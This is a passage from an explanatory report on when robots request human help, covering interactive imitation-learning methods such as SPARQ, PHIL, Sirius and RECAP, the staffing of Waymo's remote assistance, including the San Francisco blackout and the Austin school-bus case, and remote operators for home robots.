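A robot can also decide when to call by checking whether it is making progress. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) proposes a rule called SPARQ. The robot asks for help if its progress has worsened by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps, provided it has some of its feedback budget left and a minimum time has passed since its last request.

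In a test of SPARQ, a simulated arm had to pick up a cube and a program gave the help. All three methods that used help reached 100 per cent success, compared with 61 per cent without help. SPARQ used 13.2 per cent of the feedback budget, about half the 26.6 per cent used by a robot that always asked. But a robot that asked at random used 12.6 per cent, so the reduction came from asking less often, not from choosing better moments.

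Muraleedharan and Anamika J H acknowledge this and blame the simplicity of the task. The robot that asked at every step made only 1.33 requests per success, so an attempt apparently took one or two decisions, which left almost no room for good timing to help. They expect SPARQ to do better on harder tasks. They also point out that it spreads its requests more evenly, which might suit a busy person, but nobody has tested either claim with people.

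### Stepping in before the mistake

All these robots use their own estimates to decide when to call a supervisor. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a method, PHIL, that shows a person what the robot is about to do and lets the person judge. A mixed-reality headset draws the gripper's planned path in the room. The robot plans 30 actions at a time, or 1.5 seconds of movement, and makes a new plan every half-second. If the path looks wrong, the person holds a trigger and steers.

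While the person steers, the robot keeps making plans but doesn't carry them out. The computer pairs each rejected plan with what the person did from the same position, and trains the policy to prefer the person's version. The training uses the same kind of probability formula as the comparisons of clips, but the person doesn't have to answer any questions.

Jiang and colleagues tested PHIL on a real robot arm with four tasks, including folding a towel and putting a lemon in a drawer. A person gave corrections in five attempts for each combination of task, policy and number of demonstrations. For one type of policy, average success was 70.3 per cent with PHIL and 44.0 per cent with HG-DAgger. For a vision-language-action model, it was 76.9 per cent with PHIL and 57.8 per cent with HG-DAgger.

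Early corrections beat late ones on all four tasks only when the robot also learned from the rejected plans. When the robot simply copied the corrections, correcting it early helped on two tasks, made no difference on one and lowered success at folding the towel from 48 to 40 per cent. The policies trained on early corrections also made fewer unnecessary recovery movements, probably because the others had learned from late corrections to recover even when nothing was wrong.

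PHIL reduces the number of corrections a person has to make, but the person can't turn to another task between them because they have at most 1.5 seconds to react. Jiang and colleagues argue that the preview makes watching less demanding, but in their comparisons they measured the robot's performance, not the person's workload. The method suits short training sessions better than all-day operation.

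Most of the evidence on calling for help comes from programs or from a very few people:

| Test | Who supervised | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| LazyDAgger, fabric | A person | One real robot |
| ThriftyDAgger, ring | A person | One simulated arm |
| ThriftyDAgger, cable | A person | One real surgical robot |
| ThriftyDAgger, memory game | Ten people | Three simulated arms each |
| Fleet-DAgger, walking and cube-turning | Ten programs | 100 simulated robots |
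| Fleet-DAgger, pushing cubes | Two of the researchers | Four real arms |
| SPARQ | A program | One simulated arm |
| PHIL | A person | One real arm |

### When the robot is confidently wrong

A robot can choose a wrong action and not call its supervisor because it underestimates how far that action is from what the supervisor would do. In the fabric test, this caused both of LazyDAgger's failures and three of SafeDAgger's eight.

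ThriftyDAgger's novelty test can also miss a danger like this, because all five policies learn from the same person's examples. Suppose the owner gave all the demonstrations before the vase was on the shelf. The five policies could still agree almost perfectly on moving 2 centimetres to the left, straight towards the vase. Their variance would be 0.004, as before, and the robot would carry on.

The risk test offers some protection, because if the robot keeps failing from the same position, its estimated chance of success there should fall until it calls the supervisor. But this works only for failures the robot can detect, which don't include passing too close to the vase. SPARQ has the same problem, since the robot still gets the cup to the dishwasher.

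People can also change their minds after the robot has learned. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), a person taught a robot to wipe a whiteboard and then changed how they wanted it done. The robot asked for less help with SafeDAgger and EnsembleDAgger, which relies on disagreement between policies, than with LazyDAgger and the paper's own method, ConformalDAgger. With LazyDAgger, it didn't ask reliably in every attempt. ConformalDAgger widens its estimate of uncertainty when the person's actions differ from its predictions, so the estimate grew large enough to trigger a call partway through the first attempt after the change. But ConformalDAgger needs some feedback from the person before it can detect a change.

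The robot can get that feedback by requesting occasional checks at random, even when it is confident. Suppose the cup robot passes the vase three times a day and asks its owner to watch one pass in 20. If every pass is too close, the owner will see the problem after about a week on average, and the checks take very little of the owner's attention. If only one pass in 50 is too close, the same checks would take about eleven months on average to reveal it. Random checks can catch frequent mistakes, but they don't replace the stop control and fixed limits.

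## Learning from interventions on the job

A robot that decides when to call for help will miss some of its own mistakes, so a company that needs every job done properly may prefer to keep someone watching. The company can then put the robot to work before it is reliable and train it on what happens on the job. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system, Sirius, in which a person watches a robot arm and takes over whenever it goes wrong or is about to. Together, the person and the robot completed every task, and the robot learned from the takeovers to work better alone.

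### The cycle

Sirius repeats the last four of these five steps:

1. A person gives 30 to 80 demonstrations, depending on the task, and the computer trains a first policy to imitate them.
2. The arm starts work under that policy while a person watches and takes over when necessary, using the same kind of desktop controller as in HIL-SERL.
3. The computer stores every action and labels it by its source.
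4. The computer trains a new policy on all the examples so far, while the arm keeps working under the latest finished one.
5. The new policy replaces the old one.

In the experiments, each round lasted until the takeovers had produced a third as many examples as the initial demonstrations. Over three rounds, the person steered for about as long as they had spent demonstrating. Sirius trains the robot only by imitation, so it doesn't need a reward or a success detector. But it gives some examples much more weight than others.

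### How the examples are weighted

Sirius sorts examples into demonstrations, takeovers, the robot's ordinary actions, and its last 15 actions before each takeover. Those 15 actions cover about two seconds, the operator's average reaction time.

Takeovers count for more because they are rare and, as in HIL-SERL, come from situations the robot can't yet handle. The actions just before a takeover count for nothing, because they probably led to the trouble that the person had to fix. Liu and colleagues decide what share of the training each source should have, and calculate:

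**weight = intended share of training ÷ actual share of the data**

Takeovers get half of the training, demonstrations keep their actual share, and the robot's ordinary actions get what is left. In an invented batch of 100 examples, the weights would be:

| Source | Examples | Weight | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20 | 1 | 20% |
| Takeovers | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Robot's ordinary actions | 60 | 0.5 | 30% |
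| Robot's actions just before takeovers | 10 | 0 | 0% |

Training then maximizes the sum of *w* log π(*u* | *x*) over the batch, where *w* is the example's weight and π(*u* | *x*) is the probability that the policy takes the recorded action *u* in situation *x*. One example from a takeover therefore counts as much as ten of the robot's ordinary actions.

An older method, intervention-weighted regression (IWR), also gives takeovers extra weight but weights all other examples equally. If it also gave takeovers half of the total training weight, each of the other 90 examples would have a weight of about 0.56. The robot would therefore keep imitating the ten actions that made someone step in.

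The 15-action rule is crude. If the person reacts slowly, some bad actions stay in the data, and if they step in at the first sign of trouble, the computer discards some good ones. Losing a few good actions does little harm, since the robot produces plenty more. A bigger risk is that the weights grow as takeovers become rarer. If only two of the 100 examples came from takeovers, each would have a weight of 25, and one clumsy rescue could strongly affect what the robot learns. In simulation, giving takeovers half of the training worked better than giving them a larger or smaller share.

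### Results on real tasks

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two real ones: fitting two gears onto shafts, and putting a coffee pod into a drawer. After each round, they let the real arm try each task 32 times without help. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| Task and method | Demonstrations only | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gears, Sirius | 14 | 22 | 25 | 29 |
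| Gears, IWR | 14 | 18 | 20 | 23 |
| Coffee pod, Sirius | 3 | 20 | 23 | 24 |
| Coffee pod, IWR | 3 | 15 | 19 | 21 |

The robot clearly improved on both tasks, and the weights seem to matter a lot. After training to imitate all of Sirius's data without weights, the arm succeeded only 11 times with the gears, fewer than after training on the demonstrations alone, and 14 times with the coffee pod. A form of reinforcement learning that used the same data did about as badly, with 12 and 13 successes.

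The advantage over IWR is less certain. The paper claims a 27 per cent improvement over the best existing methods on real robots, but the table shows gains of 19 percentage points for the gears and 9 for the coffee pod. With 32 attempts and one training run per method, either difference could be due to chance.

Data storage also fell. By round 3, the simulated task of fitting a nut over a post had produced more than 3,000 recorded attempts. Keeping only 500 of them, about 15 per cent, worked at least as well as keeping them all, as long as the computer discarded the attempts with the fewest takeovers first. Training also reached 90 per cent success in half the time. This saves computing time and allows the robot to be updated sooner, but it doesn't save the operator any work.

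Each of these tasks had only one operator. In a longer version of the paper, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2024) had 12 students each give 50 demonstrations and supervise 150 attempts at the nut task. The students steered for 32 per cent of the steps on average, with a range of 19 to 57 per cent. Policies trained on a single student's data succeeded 45 to 73 per cent of the time, depending on the student. Sirius still beat IWR on the pooled data, but data from the best group of students produced a better policy than the same amount of data drawn from all of them. A company that pays operators therefore has good reason to choose and train them carefully.

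### Less steering, but the same watching

People did a smaller share of the work with each round, and on the nut task they also took over less often and more briefly. The robot needed very little help in ten consecutive attempts at the gear task after round 3, but the operator had to watch all ten because nobody knew in advance which ones would go wrong.

A rough estimate for the nut task shows how much longer an operator can spend watching than steering. At the speed implied by the operator's reaction time, an average attempt in the student study lasted about 25 seconds, so watching 3,000 of them would take nearly 21 hours. Three rounds of takeovers, which together match the length of the 50 demonstrations, would take only about 20 minutes of steering. Reducing the steering further would hardly help the operator, who would benefit much more from being able to leave while the robot works.

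### A monitor that learns from takeovers

To make that possible, the same group at the University of Texas at Austin built a monitor that watches the robot in the person's place. In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to recognize the moments just before a takeover. Sirius doesn't use the actions from these moments to train the policy, but they show what a person considers dangerous. The network doesn't need examples of actual failures, which would be hard to collect on a working robot.

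A second network predicts what will happen if the robot carries on. At each step it generates 200 possible futures, each ten steps long. The monitor calls a person if these futures look unlike the demonstrations, or if they repeatedly resemble moments when people took over. The person then watches and decides whether to step in.

With this monitor, the real arm and its supervisor completed 92.5 per cent of the coffee-pod attempts and 82.9 per cent of the gear attempts in round 3. With ThriftyDAgger and the same number of takeovers, they completed 57.5 and 70 per cent. That is a big improvement, but Sirius had achieved 100 per cent on similar tasks with someone watching all the time, so letting the person look away led to more failures.

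The group's next system, Sirius-Fleet, monitors robots that share one policy for many tasks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, tested it on 12 simulated kitchen tasks and ten real ones. It also adjusts how readily it calls. The computer measures how unfamiliar each situation is, and treats it as a warning if it is more unfamiliar than θ per cent of a set of reference situations:

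θ = 95.2 − 17.7*e*^(−3.2*r*)

where *r* is the share of the work that the robot has been doing itself. If *r* is 0.2, the threshold flags about 14 per cent of the reference situations, and if *r* is 0.9, about 6 per cent. The person therefore gets fewer calls about tasks the robot does well. (The printed formula uses the person's share instead of the robot's, which would make the monitor more relaxed about worse robots. The paper's graph and description imply the version above.)

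With people answering their calls for help, the robots succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time, both in simulation and on real hardware. The monitor needs takeovers to learn from before it can start, so people still had to watch the whole first round. That round took 1,000 attempts across the ten real tasks, in addition to 500 demonstrations. Only five operators took part, and the tasks were slow, with errors that were easy to correct.

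Liu and colleagues measure efficiency by comparing the success rate with the number of takeovers. A false alarm doesn't lower measured efficiency if the person looks and decides not to step in, but it still interrupts them. To find out whether supervisors can do other work, researchers would have to record how long they go between interruptions.

### Corrections in a general-purpose model

Sirius trained a small policy for each task. The company Physical Intelligence has applied a similar idea to a large vision-language-action model that it had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. Its method, RECAP, combines demonstrations, corrections by expert operators and the robot's own attempts (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π*0.6*).

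After each attempt, people judge whether it succeeded. From these judgements, a second network learns to estimate how many steps remain until the task is complete, with failures counting as very long. The computer then compares its estimates one second apart, which is 50 steps:

**advantage = steps left before − steps left after − 50**

Suppose a robot folding a shirt has an estimated 500 steps left. A second later, after 50 steps, the estimate should be 450. If it is 430, the advantage is 20, because the robot has progressed faster than expected. If the robot fumbles and the estimate is 480, the advantage is −30.

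The computer adds "Advantage: positive" to the model's input if the advantage is above a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" if it isn't. The computer usually sets the threshold so that about 40 per cent of the robot's recent experience counts as positive. The model trains on both kinds, so it learns which actions go with which label. When the robot works, the model always gets the positive label, which makes it choose the kind of action that went well. Sirius, by contrast, learns nothing from the actions it discards.

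RECAP always gives corrections the positive label, regardless of the estimates. Amin and colleagues admit that this assumes the expert is always right, and that even experts don't correct consistently. In the *Q-OIL* experiment, people's takeovers were often no better than the robot's own actions, which is another reason to doubt the assumption. In RECAP, though, corrections mainly deal with large mistakes, while the robot's own attempts improve speed and fine detail. The robot became so fast with T-shirts and shorts that people found it hard to correct at all.

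### What RECAP gained and what it took

RECAP more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for espresso drinks and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations. The success rate was above 90 per cent on every main task except varied laundry. The company also reports that the robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

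These are the company's own figures, but other developers have started to use the method. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts it to humanoid robots for shops, using a different model, GR00T, and also treats every correction as positive. This can't confirm the espresso results, because the robot and the work are different, but it suggests that the method isn't tied to one company's model.

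Physical Intelligence discloses how many attempts it recorded for each task:

| Task | Attempts without corrections | Attempts with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts, two rounds | 600 | 0 |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 |
| Espresso, one round | 414 | 429 |
| Cardboard boxes, two rounds | 1,200 | 720 |

(For the boxes, the main text calls the 1,200 attempts autonomous, while the appendix calls them demonstrations. If the appendix is right, people did far more of the work.)

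The company reports how many attempts were made but not how long they took. If each corrected box attempt took ten minutes, the time limit in the tests, an expert would have had to stand by for 120 hours, ready to step in. People also judged the attempts and put things back between them. That effort may be worthwhile in a factory that assembles boxes all year, but it is a slow way to adapt to one person because the company retrains the model only after collecting a whole batch of data.

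### Whose wishes does the robot learn?

In a factory, the company that pays for the boxes can tell the operators what a good box looks like, so a correction usually reflects what the customer wants. In a home, the operator and the customer may want different things. An operator can see that the cup robot is about to drop a cup, and almost any owner would want the operator to step in. But the operator doesn't know that this household keeps the bottom rack free for pans or loads its plates by size.

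If the operator takes over and loads the plates in their own way, Sirius gives those actions ten times the weight of the robot's ordinary ones, as in the invented batch, and RECAP labels them positive. Neither method can separate the part of the correction that saved a plate from the part that was only the operator's habit.

The robot also learns when the operator doesn't intervene. An operator who doesn't know about the grandmother's vase will let the arm pass close to it. Sirius treats the pass as ordinary robot behaviour and keeps imitating it. RECAP may even label it positive, since the shorter route saves time. A monitor trained on the operator's takeovers is unlikely to flag it either. The owner might move the vase or restack the plates every evening, but a system that records only takeovers would miss those corrections.

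RECAP can learn a specific preference if people make it part of the definition of success. In one test, a folded T-shirt counted as a success only if its collar was centred and faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time. According to the paper's main text, this took no corrections, but the appendix lists 658 corrected attempts for the same test. A company could make 1,200 attempts to teach a rule that suits most of its customers, but a cup robot that loads the dishwasher three times a day would need 400 days to make that many in one home.

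Pooling corrections from many homes would speed up learning, but households have different preferences. If 90 households want glasses on the top rack and ten want them on the bottom, a single policy that can't tell the homes apart will tend to use the top rack in all of them. The computer would have to label each correction with the household as well as the source, and use it in other homes only if it concerned something general, such as a poor grip.

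Telling the operators what each household wants would probably be cheaper. An owner could spend ten minutes writing down a few rules for the operators to follow in every correction they make in that home. The robot's written instructions could include the same rules, although it would need enough training to apply them in practice. The owner would still have to correct the robot on anything the rules left out, and the robot should give those corrections priority over an operator's, except where they conflict with a fixed safety limit.

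## Paid remote supervisors for robotaxis and home robots

Some companies already pay remote staff to help robots that work among the public. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has published enough figures to estimate roughly how much staff time each ride can take. Companies that offer home robots have published much less, but a person who steers a robot through an hour of cleaning spends far more time helping than a Waymo agent does on a ride.

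### What a Waymo agent does

When a driverless Waymo taxi is unsure about something, such as how to get past a blocked lane, it sends a question to a pool of remote agents. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the agents give advice that the cars can use or reject, and they don't drive the cars or watch them between questions.

According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), software passes each question from a car to a free agent with the right training, who answers it and returns to the pool. Some questions are as simple as whether the car is clean. For others, the agent suggests a path around an obstacle. Answers take seconds on average. The cars ask even when they could confidently carry on without help, and Waymo says they resolve the vast majority of questions themselves before an agent replies.

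A senior team in the US deals with crashes, the police and towing. After a Waymo car hit a student near an elementary school, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision near elementary*. The team can also move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, though Waymo says it has never done this outside training (Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026)).

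### Less than two minutes per ride

On 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any given time and 3,000 vehicles, which drove over 4 million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week. These figures give a budget for human help:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per agent on duty | 3,000 ÷ 70 | about 43 |
| Agent-hours per week | 70 × 24 × 7 | 11,760 |
| Duty time per ride | 11,760 × 60 ÷ 400,000 | at most about 1.8 minutes |
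| Duty time per mile | 11,760 × 3,600 ÷ 4,000,000 | at most about 10.6 seconds |

The calculation assumes that 70 agents are on duty day and night. Waymo plans its staffing by city and time of day, so the real number probably varies. Duty time also includes dealing with crashes and waiting for the next question, whereas Fleet-DAgger's return on human effort counts only the time spent helping. The average ride therefore gets less than 1.8 minutes of help.

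If an agent costs $20 an hour (an invented figure), the 1.8 minutes of agent time per ride cost about 60 cents. Waymo also pays cleaners, mechanics and people who collect stranded cars, which adds to the human cost of a ride. Keeping 70 agents on duty at all times takes 11,760 hours of work a week, so Waymo needs at least 294 agents if each works 40 hours.

The service has grown since February. Mondaq's *Waymo Releases New Custom Chip* reports that earlier in 2026 Waymo reached 500,000 paid rides a week. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) calculates from state data that California alone accounted for about 357,000 a week in September. *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare For Waymo's Fleet* (King, 2026) puts the fleet at over 3,800 vehicles that month.

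If 70 agents were still on duty, 500,000 rides would leave 1.4 minutes of agent time per ride, and each agent would cover about 54 vehicles. Waymo may have hired more agents since, but it doesn't appear to have published a newer count.

### How many robots one person can serve

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can serve. It depends on how long each robot runs alone and how long each request takes:

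**fan-out = (time alone + time per request) ÷ time per request**

Suppose a car drives alone for 21 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of an agent's time, including the time to understand the scene. The agent is busy with that car for half a minute in every 21.5, so one agent could serve 43 cars. Doubling the time the car drives alone or halving the time per request would raise that number to 85.

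These invented numbers match Waymo's ratio, but they would require the agent to work without a break and the cars to request help one at a time. If agents were busy for only a fifth of their time, each of the 43 cars could request help only once every 1 hour 47 minutes. Both rates fit the same staffing ratio, so we can't tell from it how often the cars need help.

Comparisons between companies need the same caution, because Pony.ai's remote operators may do different work from Waymo's. According to Human Progress, Pony.ai, a Chinese company, reported one remote operator for every 20 vehicles in early 2025 and was aiming for one for every 30. Chinese regulators had long required about one for every three.

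Fan-out is an average, and it can fall sharply when many robots need help for the same reason. Suppose each of 3,000 cars drives alone for an hour between questions, and each question takes an agent 30 seconds to answer. The fan-out is 121, so about 25 agents could answer every question, and a staff of 70 is more than enough. Then a power cut turns off the traffic lights, and 800 of the cars need an answer at each affected junction, with two minutes of driving in between. For those cars, the fan-out drops to 5, and serving them without delay would take 160 agents. If only 45 are available, they can answer 90 questions a minute, and each car waits more than six minutes for each answer.

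An hour of this would add about 5,400 questions to the half a million that the fleet sends in a normal week. The weekly average would rise by only about 1 per cent, so nobody could tell from it that hundreds of cars had been stopped at junctions.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. The cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote agent and waited for it before going.

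The first few hours passed without notable problems. At about 5 pm, the number of requests rose well above normal, and some cars waited at junctions for replies. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Over the 11 hours, the cars made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and met the regulator's definition of a car that can't proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself, and at most 63 ended with a person collecting the car. Not all of the stops involved dark traffic lights, and Waymo says it can't tell in every case whether the car really needed help.

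Most crossings evidently went well, since Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) counts more than 7,000 dark signals that its cars passed that day. But the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. The surge in requests also slowed Waymo's answers on its hotline for emergency crews, who were calling about the same stuck cars.

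Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Agents who answer questions in the order they arrive may therefore help a car that still can't move because the car in front of it is waiting its turn. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

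Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in questions from its cars about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as blacked out for all of its cars, which then send fewer questions. One person's judgement can thus replace hundreds of identical answers, which is much cheaper than keeping enough agents on duty for the busiest day of the year.

### What seven companies told a senator

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies that run self-driving vehicles how often their remote staff step in. All seven declined to say, according to his office's March report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

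Waymo objected that the number of requests would reveal trade secrets and isn't a good measure of its system, because the cars resolve most questions themselves. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, objected that companies count requests differently, so the figures could mislead. These objections are reasonable for a raw count, but weaker for a count of the times a vehicle couldn't continue until a person replied, which is closer to what the public needs to know. Waymo also listed its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, although the same letter contains both numbers needed to calculate it.

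Some companies were more open about the delay in sending information between vehicle and agent, in thousandths of a second:

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst delay reported |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 | Not given |
| Waymo, agents in the Philippines | 250 | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 | Not given |
| Motional | 300 to the agent, 80 back | Not given |
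| Zoox | Not given | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

Markey's office considers the longer delays a safety risk and cites research that found a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous. But most of these companies' remote staff only give advice, and the report acknowledges that no standard exists for that work. If a stopped car waits several seconds for an answer, an extra tenth of a second matters little. The wait for a free agent can be far longer, as happened during the blackout.

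Delay matters more at Tesla, whose staff may drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. Tesla replied that its software checks the connection first, but gave no figures.

Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with staff abroad. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where they need a Philippine driving licence and learn the road rules of the places they serve. Markey's office argues that they should hold US licences. Error rates for the two groups could strengthen its case, but none of the companies' letters includes an error rate for any of its staff.

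The letters describe working hours, which probably affect how carefully people answer. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, uses 12-hour shifts. Waymo's typical shifts last nine hours, and its agents can log out for a break when tired. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work.

Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate (Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*). The bill he announced in March would set standards for where staff work, what qualifications they need and how long delays can be, and would require companies to report on remote help (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey).

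### The school bus in Austin

Remote help can also make a car's behaviour worse. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, gives a preliminary account of one case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so traffic in both directions had to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. After three other cars had passed the bus, the Waymo car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

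All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles reject unsafe advice. This assurance is most convincing for advice that the vehicle can check. Motional, for example, writes that its car won't follow a suggested path if it detects an object in the way. The Waymo car sent its query about the bus to get a person's judgement of the scene. It could have compared the answer with its own estimate, but the query would have served little purpose if the car's estimate took priority whenever the two differed.

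As a safeguard, a company could put questions like this to two agents and keep the car stopped unless both say it can go. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent wrongly says yes once in 100 times. If their mistakes are independent, both would wrongly say yes only once in 10,000 times, but an unclear camera image might mislead both agents and make joint mistakes more common. Asking a second agent would double the time agents spend on these questions, but they are probably a small share of the total.

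Markey's office suggests that the agent may have lacked a US licence or seen outdated images. The NTSB's preliminary account supports neither explanation, and the first is unlikely because the agent was in Michigan. The NTSB was still investigating the cause when it published the account.

Waymo's problem with school buses is also larger than one wrong answer. Texas officials had counted at least 19 times that its cars illegally passed stopped school buses when the company issued a recall in December 2025, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The recall was a software update for 3,067 vehicles. The NTSB later began investigating another pass, which happened on 25 March 2026 (Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026)).

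Remote agents can't help with a danger that the car doesn't recognize, because nobody watches the car between its requests for help. In May 2026, Waymo took its cars off freeways across the US after several had driven into closed construction zones. Three more cars later drove into a closure on a California freeway, and in November the state banned Waymo from all of its freeways, according to *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, an article by the public transport campaigner Hatlestad (2026). Hatlestad doesn't say whether any of the cars had asked for help.

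Public records may not be enough to answer such questions. Waymo treats the length of its cars' stops as confidential in its regular reports to the state, and *Millions of Trips, 'Waymo' Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) describes the public versions of these reports as highly redacted.

### Help doesn't always become learning

An agent's answer gets one car moving, but it can improve the fleet's driving only if the company stores the answer with the car's sensor data and trains on both, much as Sirius and RECAP do with operators' corrections.

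Of the seven companies, Motional is the clearest about doing this. It says that path plans reviewed by its staff can become training data and reduce the need for help. In 2022, about 90 per cent of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6 per cent now. Motional attributes the drop to better lane changes and other avoidance skills. These figures are shares of all interactions, so they don't show whether the total number has fallen.

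Waymo writes in the letter that its cars now request help much less often per mile because its driving system has improved, but it doesn't say whether agents' answers contributed to the improvement. Engineers could have made the same improvement with simulation, better sensors or data from ordinary driving.

### A cleaning robot at $30 an hour

In 2026, Tau Robotics began offering human-shaped cleaning robots in San Francisco for $30 an hour, in a pilot open to 1,000 invited households. The robots vacuum, clean kitchen counters and take out the rubbish, and each costs $50,000 to make. CBS News reports that technicians wearing virtual-reality goggles supervise the robots remotely and step in when a robot gets stuck (*Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen and take out the...*).

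The technicians direct robots as well as rescue them. Alexander Koch, who runs Tau, told CBS News that a robot doesn't know where to vacuum and that this is "directed by mostly humans at the moment". Technicians also have to keep people and robots apart, and can make a robot lie down if something goes wrong. They therefore have to watch the robots, while Waymo's agents only answer questions. Koch expects to phase out the technicians in about 2028 or 2029.

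Tau's price puts some pressure on the number of technicians. Suppose a technician costs the company $30 an hour, and a robot costs $10 an hour because it lasts for 5,000 hours of cleaning. (Both figures are invented, and the sum leaves out transport and repairs.)

| Robots per technician | Cost per hour of cleaning | Result at a price of $30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | $10 loss |
| 1.5 | $30 | Breaks even |
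| 2 | $25 | $5 profit |
| 4 | $17.50 | $12.50 profit |

By the fan-out formula, one technician can serve two robots only if each robot works alone for at least as long as it needs help. A robot that needs five minutes of steering to clean a counter must then work alone for at least five minutes. That time would have to be longer in practice, because the technician also has to watch for people who come too close. CBS News doesn't report how many robots each technician covers.

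### NEO's scheduled operators

1X Technologies sells a humanoid home robot called NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month. According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, NEO can do simple things by itself, such as opening a door, but probably can't handle a task that takes more than 30 seconds. For longer chores, the owner books a session in an app, and a 1X employee operates the robot from California.

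In such a session, one person steers one robot, so the fan-out is 1. An hour-long session takes 34 times as much human time as Waymo can spend, at most, on an average ride. If a subscriber booked an hour every day, the $499 monthly fee would come to about $17 an hour for the robot and the operator together. BGR doesn't mention a limit on sessions, but 1X would presumably need one.

The Los Angeles Times' *As Californian companies race to manufacture and deploy thousands of humanoid robots* reported in 2026 that 1X had 10,000 preorders and expected its first shipment later that year. If operators spent an hour a day helping each of those customers, they would work 10,000 hours a day, compared with 1,680 for all of Waymo's agents. But the 10,000 figure counts preorders, not robots in use, and neither article reports how many NEOs have reached homes or how much of their work operators do.

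Most chores can wait, which gives home robots an advantage over robotaxis. A company can spread its sessions over the day, and a home robot that stops doesn't block emergency vehicles. Staff could therefore be busy for more of their shift than Waymo's agents can safely be. But many owners may want their cleaning done while they are at work, which would bring back some of the peaks in demand.

### The operators and the price of their data

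Some operators steer robots so that their employers can sell the recordings, without ever working in a customer's home, even remotely. Fernando Flores, who works for the company Encord, told the Los Angeles Times that he can spend eight hours a day guiding robot arms as they pour the same cup of coffee. He checks for spills, empties the cup and starts again, hundreds of times. He said that the repetition can be uncomfortable, but that the work takes skill and thought.

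Encord charges up to $1,000 an hour for training data. At that price, the 300 one-minute demonstrations in the earlier technician example would cost $5,000, or about ten months of a NEO subscription. A household can't spread that cost over thousands of robots, as a manufacturer can.

The price may also explain why a company might clean homes at a loss. Tau uses video from its robots to train its AI, and 1X hopes to make NEO fully autonomous with data that early customers agree to share. Video from a customer's kitchen shows the clutter of a real home, which Encord has to recreate in a furnished test site. An hour of it may still be worth less than $1,000, because nobody has arranged the scene or checked the recording.

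It may also include more mistakes, whereas Flores deletes any attempt in which he spills the coffee. When technicians rescue robots in real homes, the company can save examples of recovery, which robots also need.

### Strangers in the house

Remote help in a home takes away some of the household's privacy, which isn't among the five measures of feedback cost. Motional's agents see only what a car's exterior cameras show, while an operator steering NEO can see and hear what happens in the owner's home. Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that a robot's cameras could also record things like bills and receipts.

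NEO's operators connect only when the owner asks, and the robot's ears light up blue while they are connected. Owners can opt out of some data collection. Koch responded to the same privacy concern by saying that Tau has "full control" over the data it collects, which protects customers from outsiders but not from Tau. Neither arrangement does much to protect a visitor who doesn't know that blue ears mean an operator is connected.

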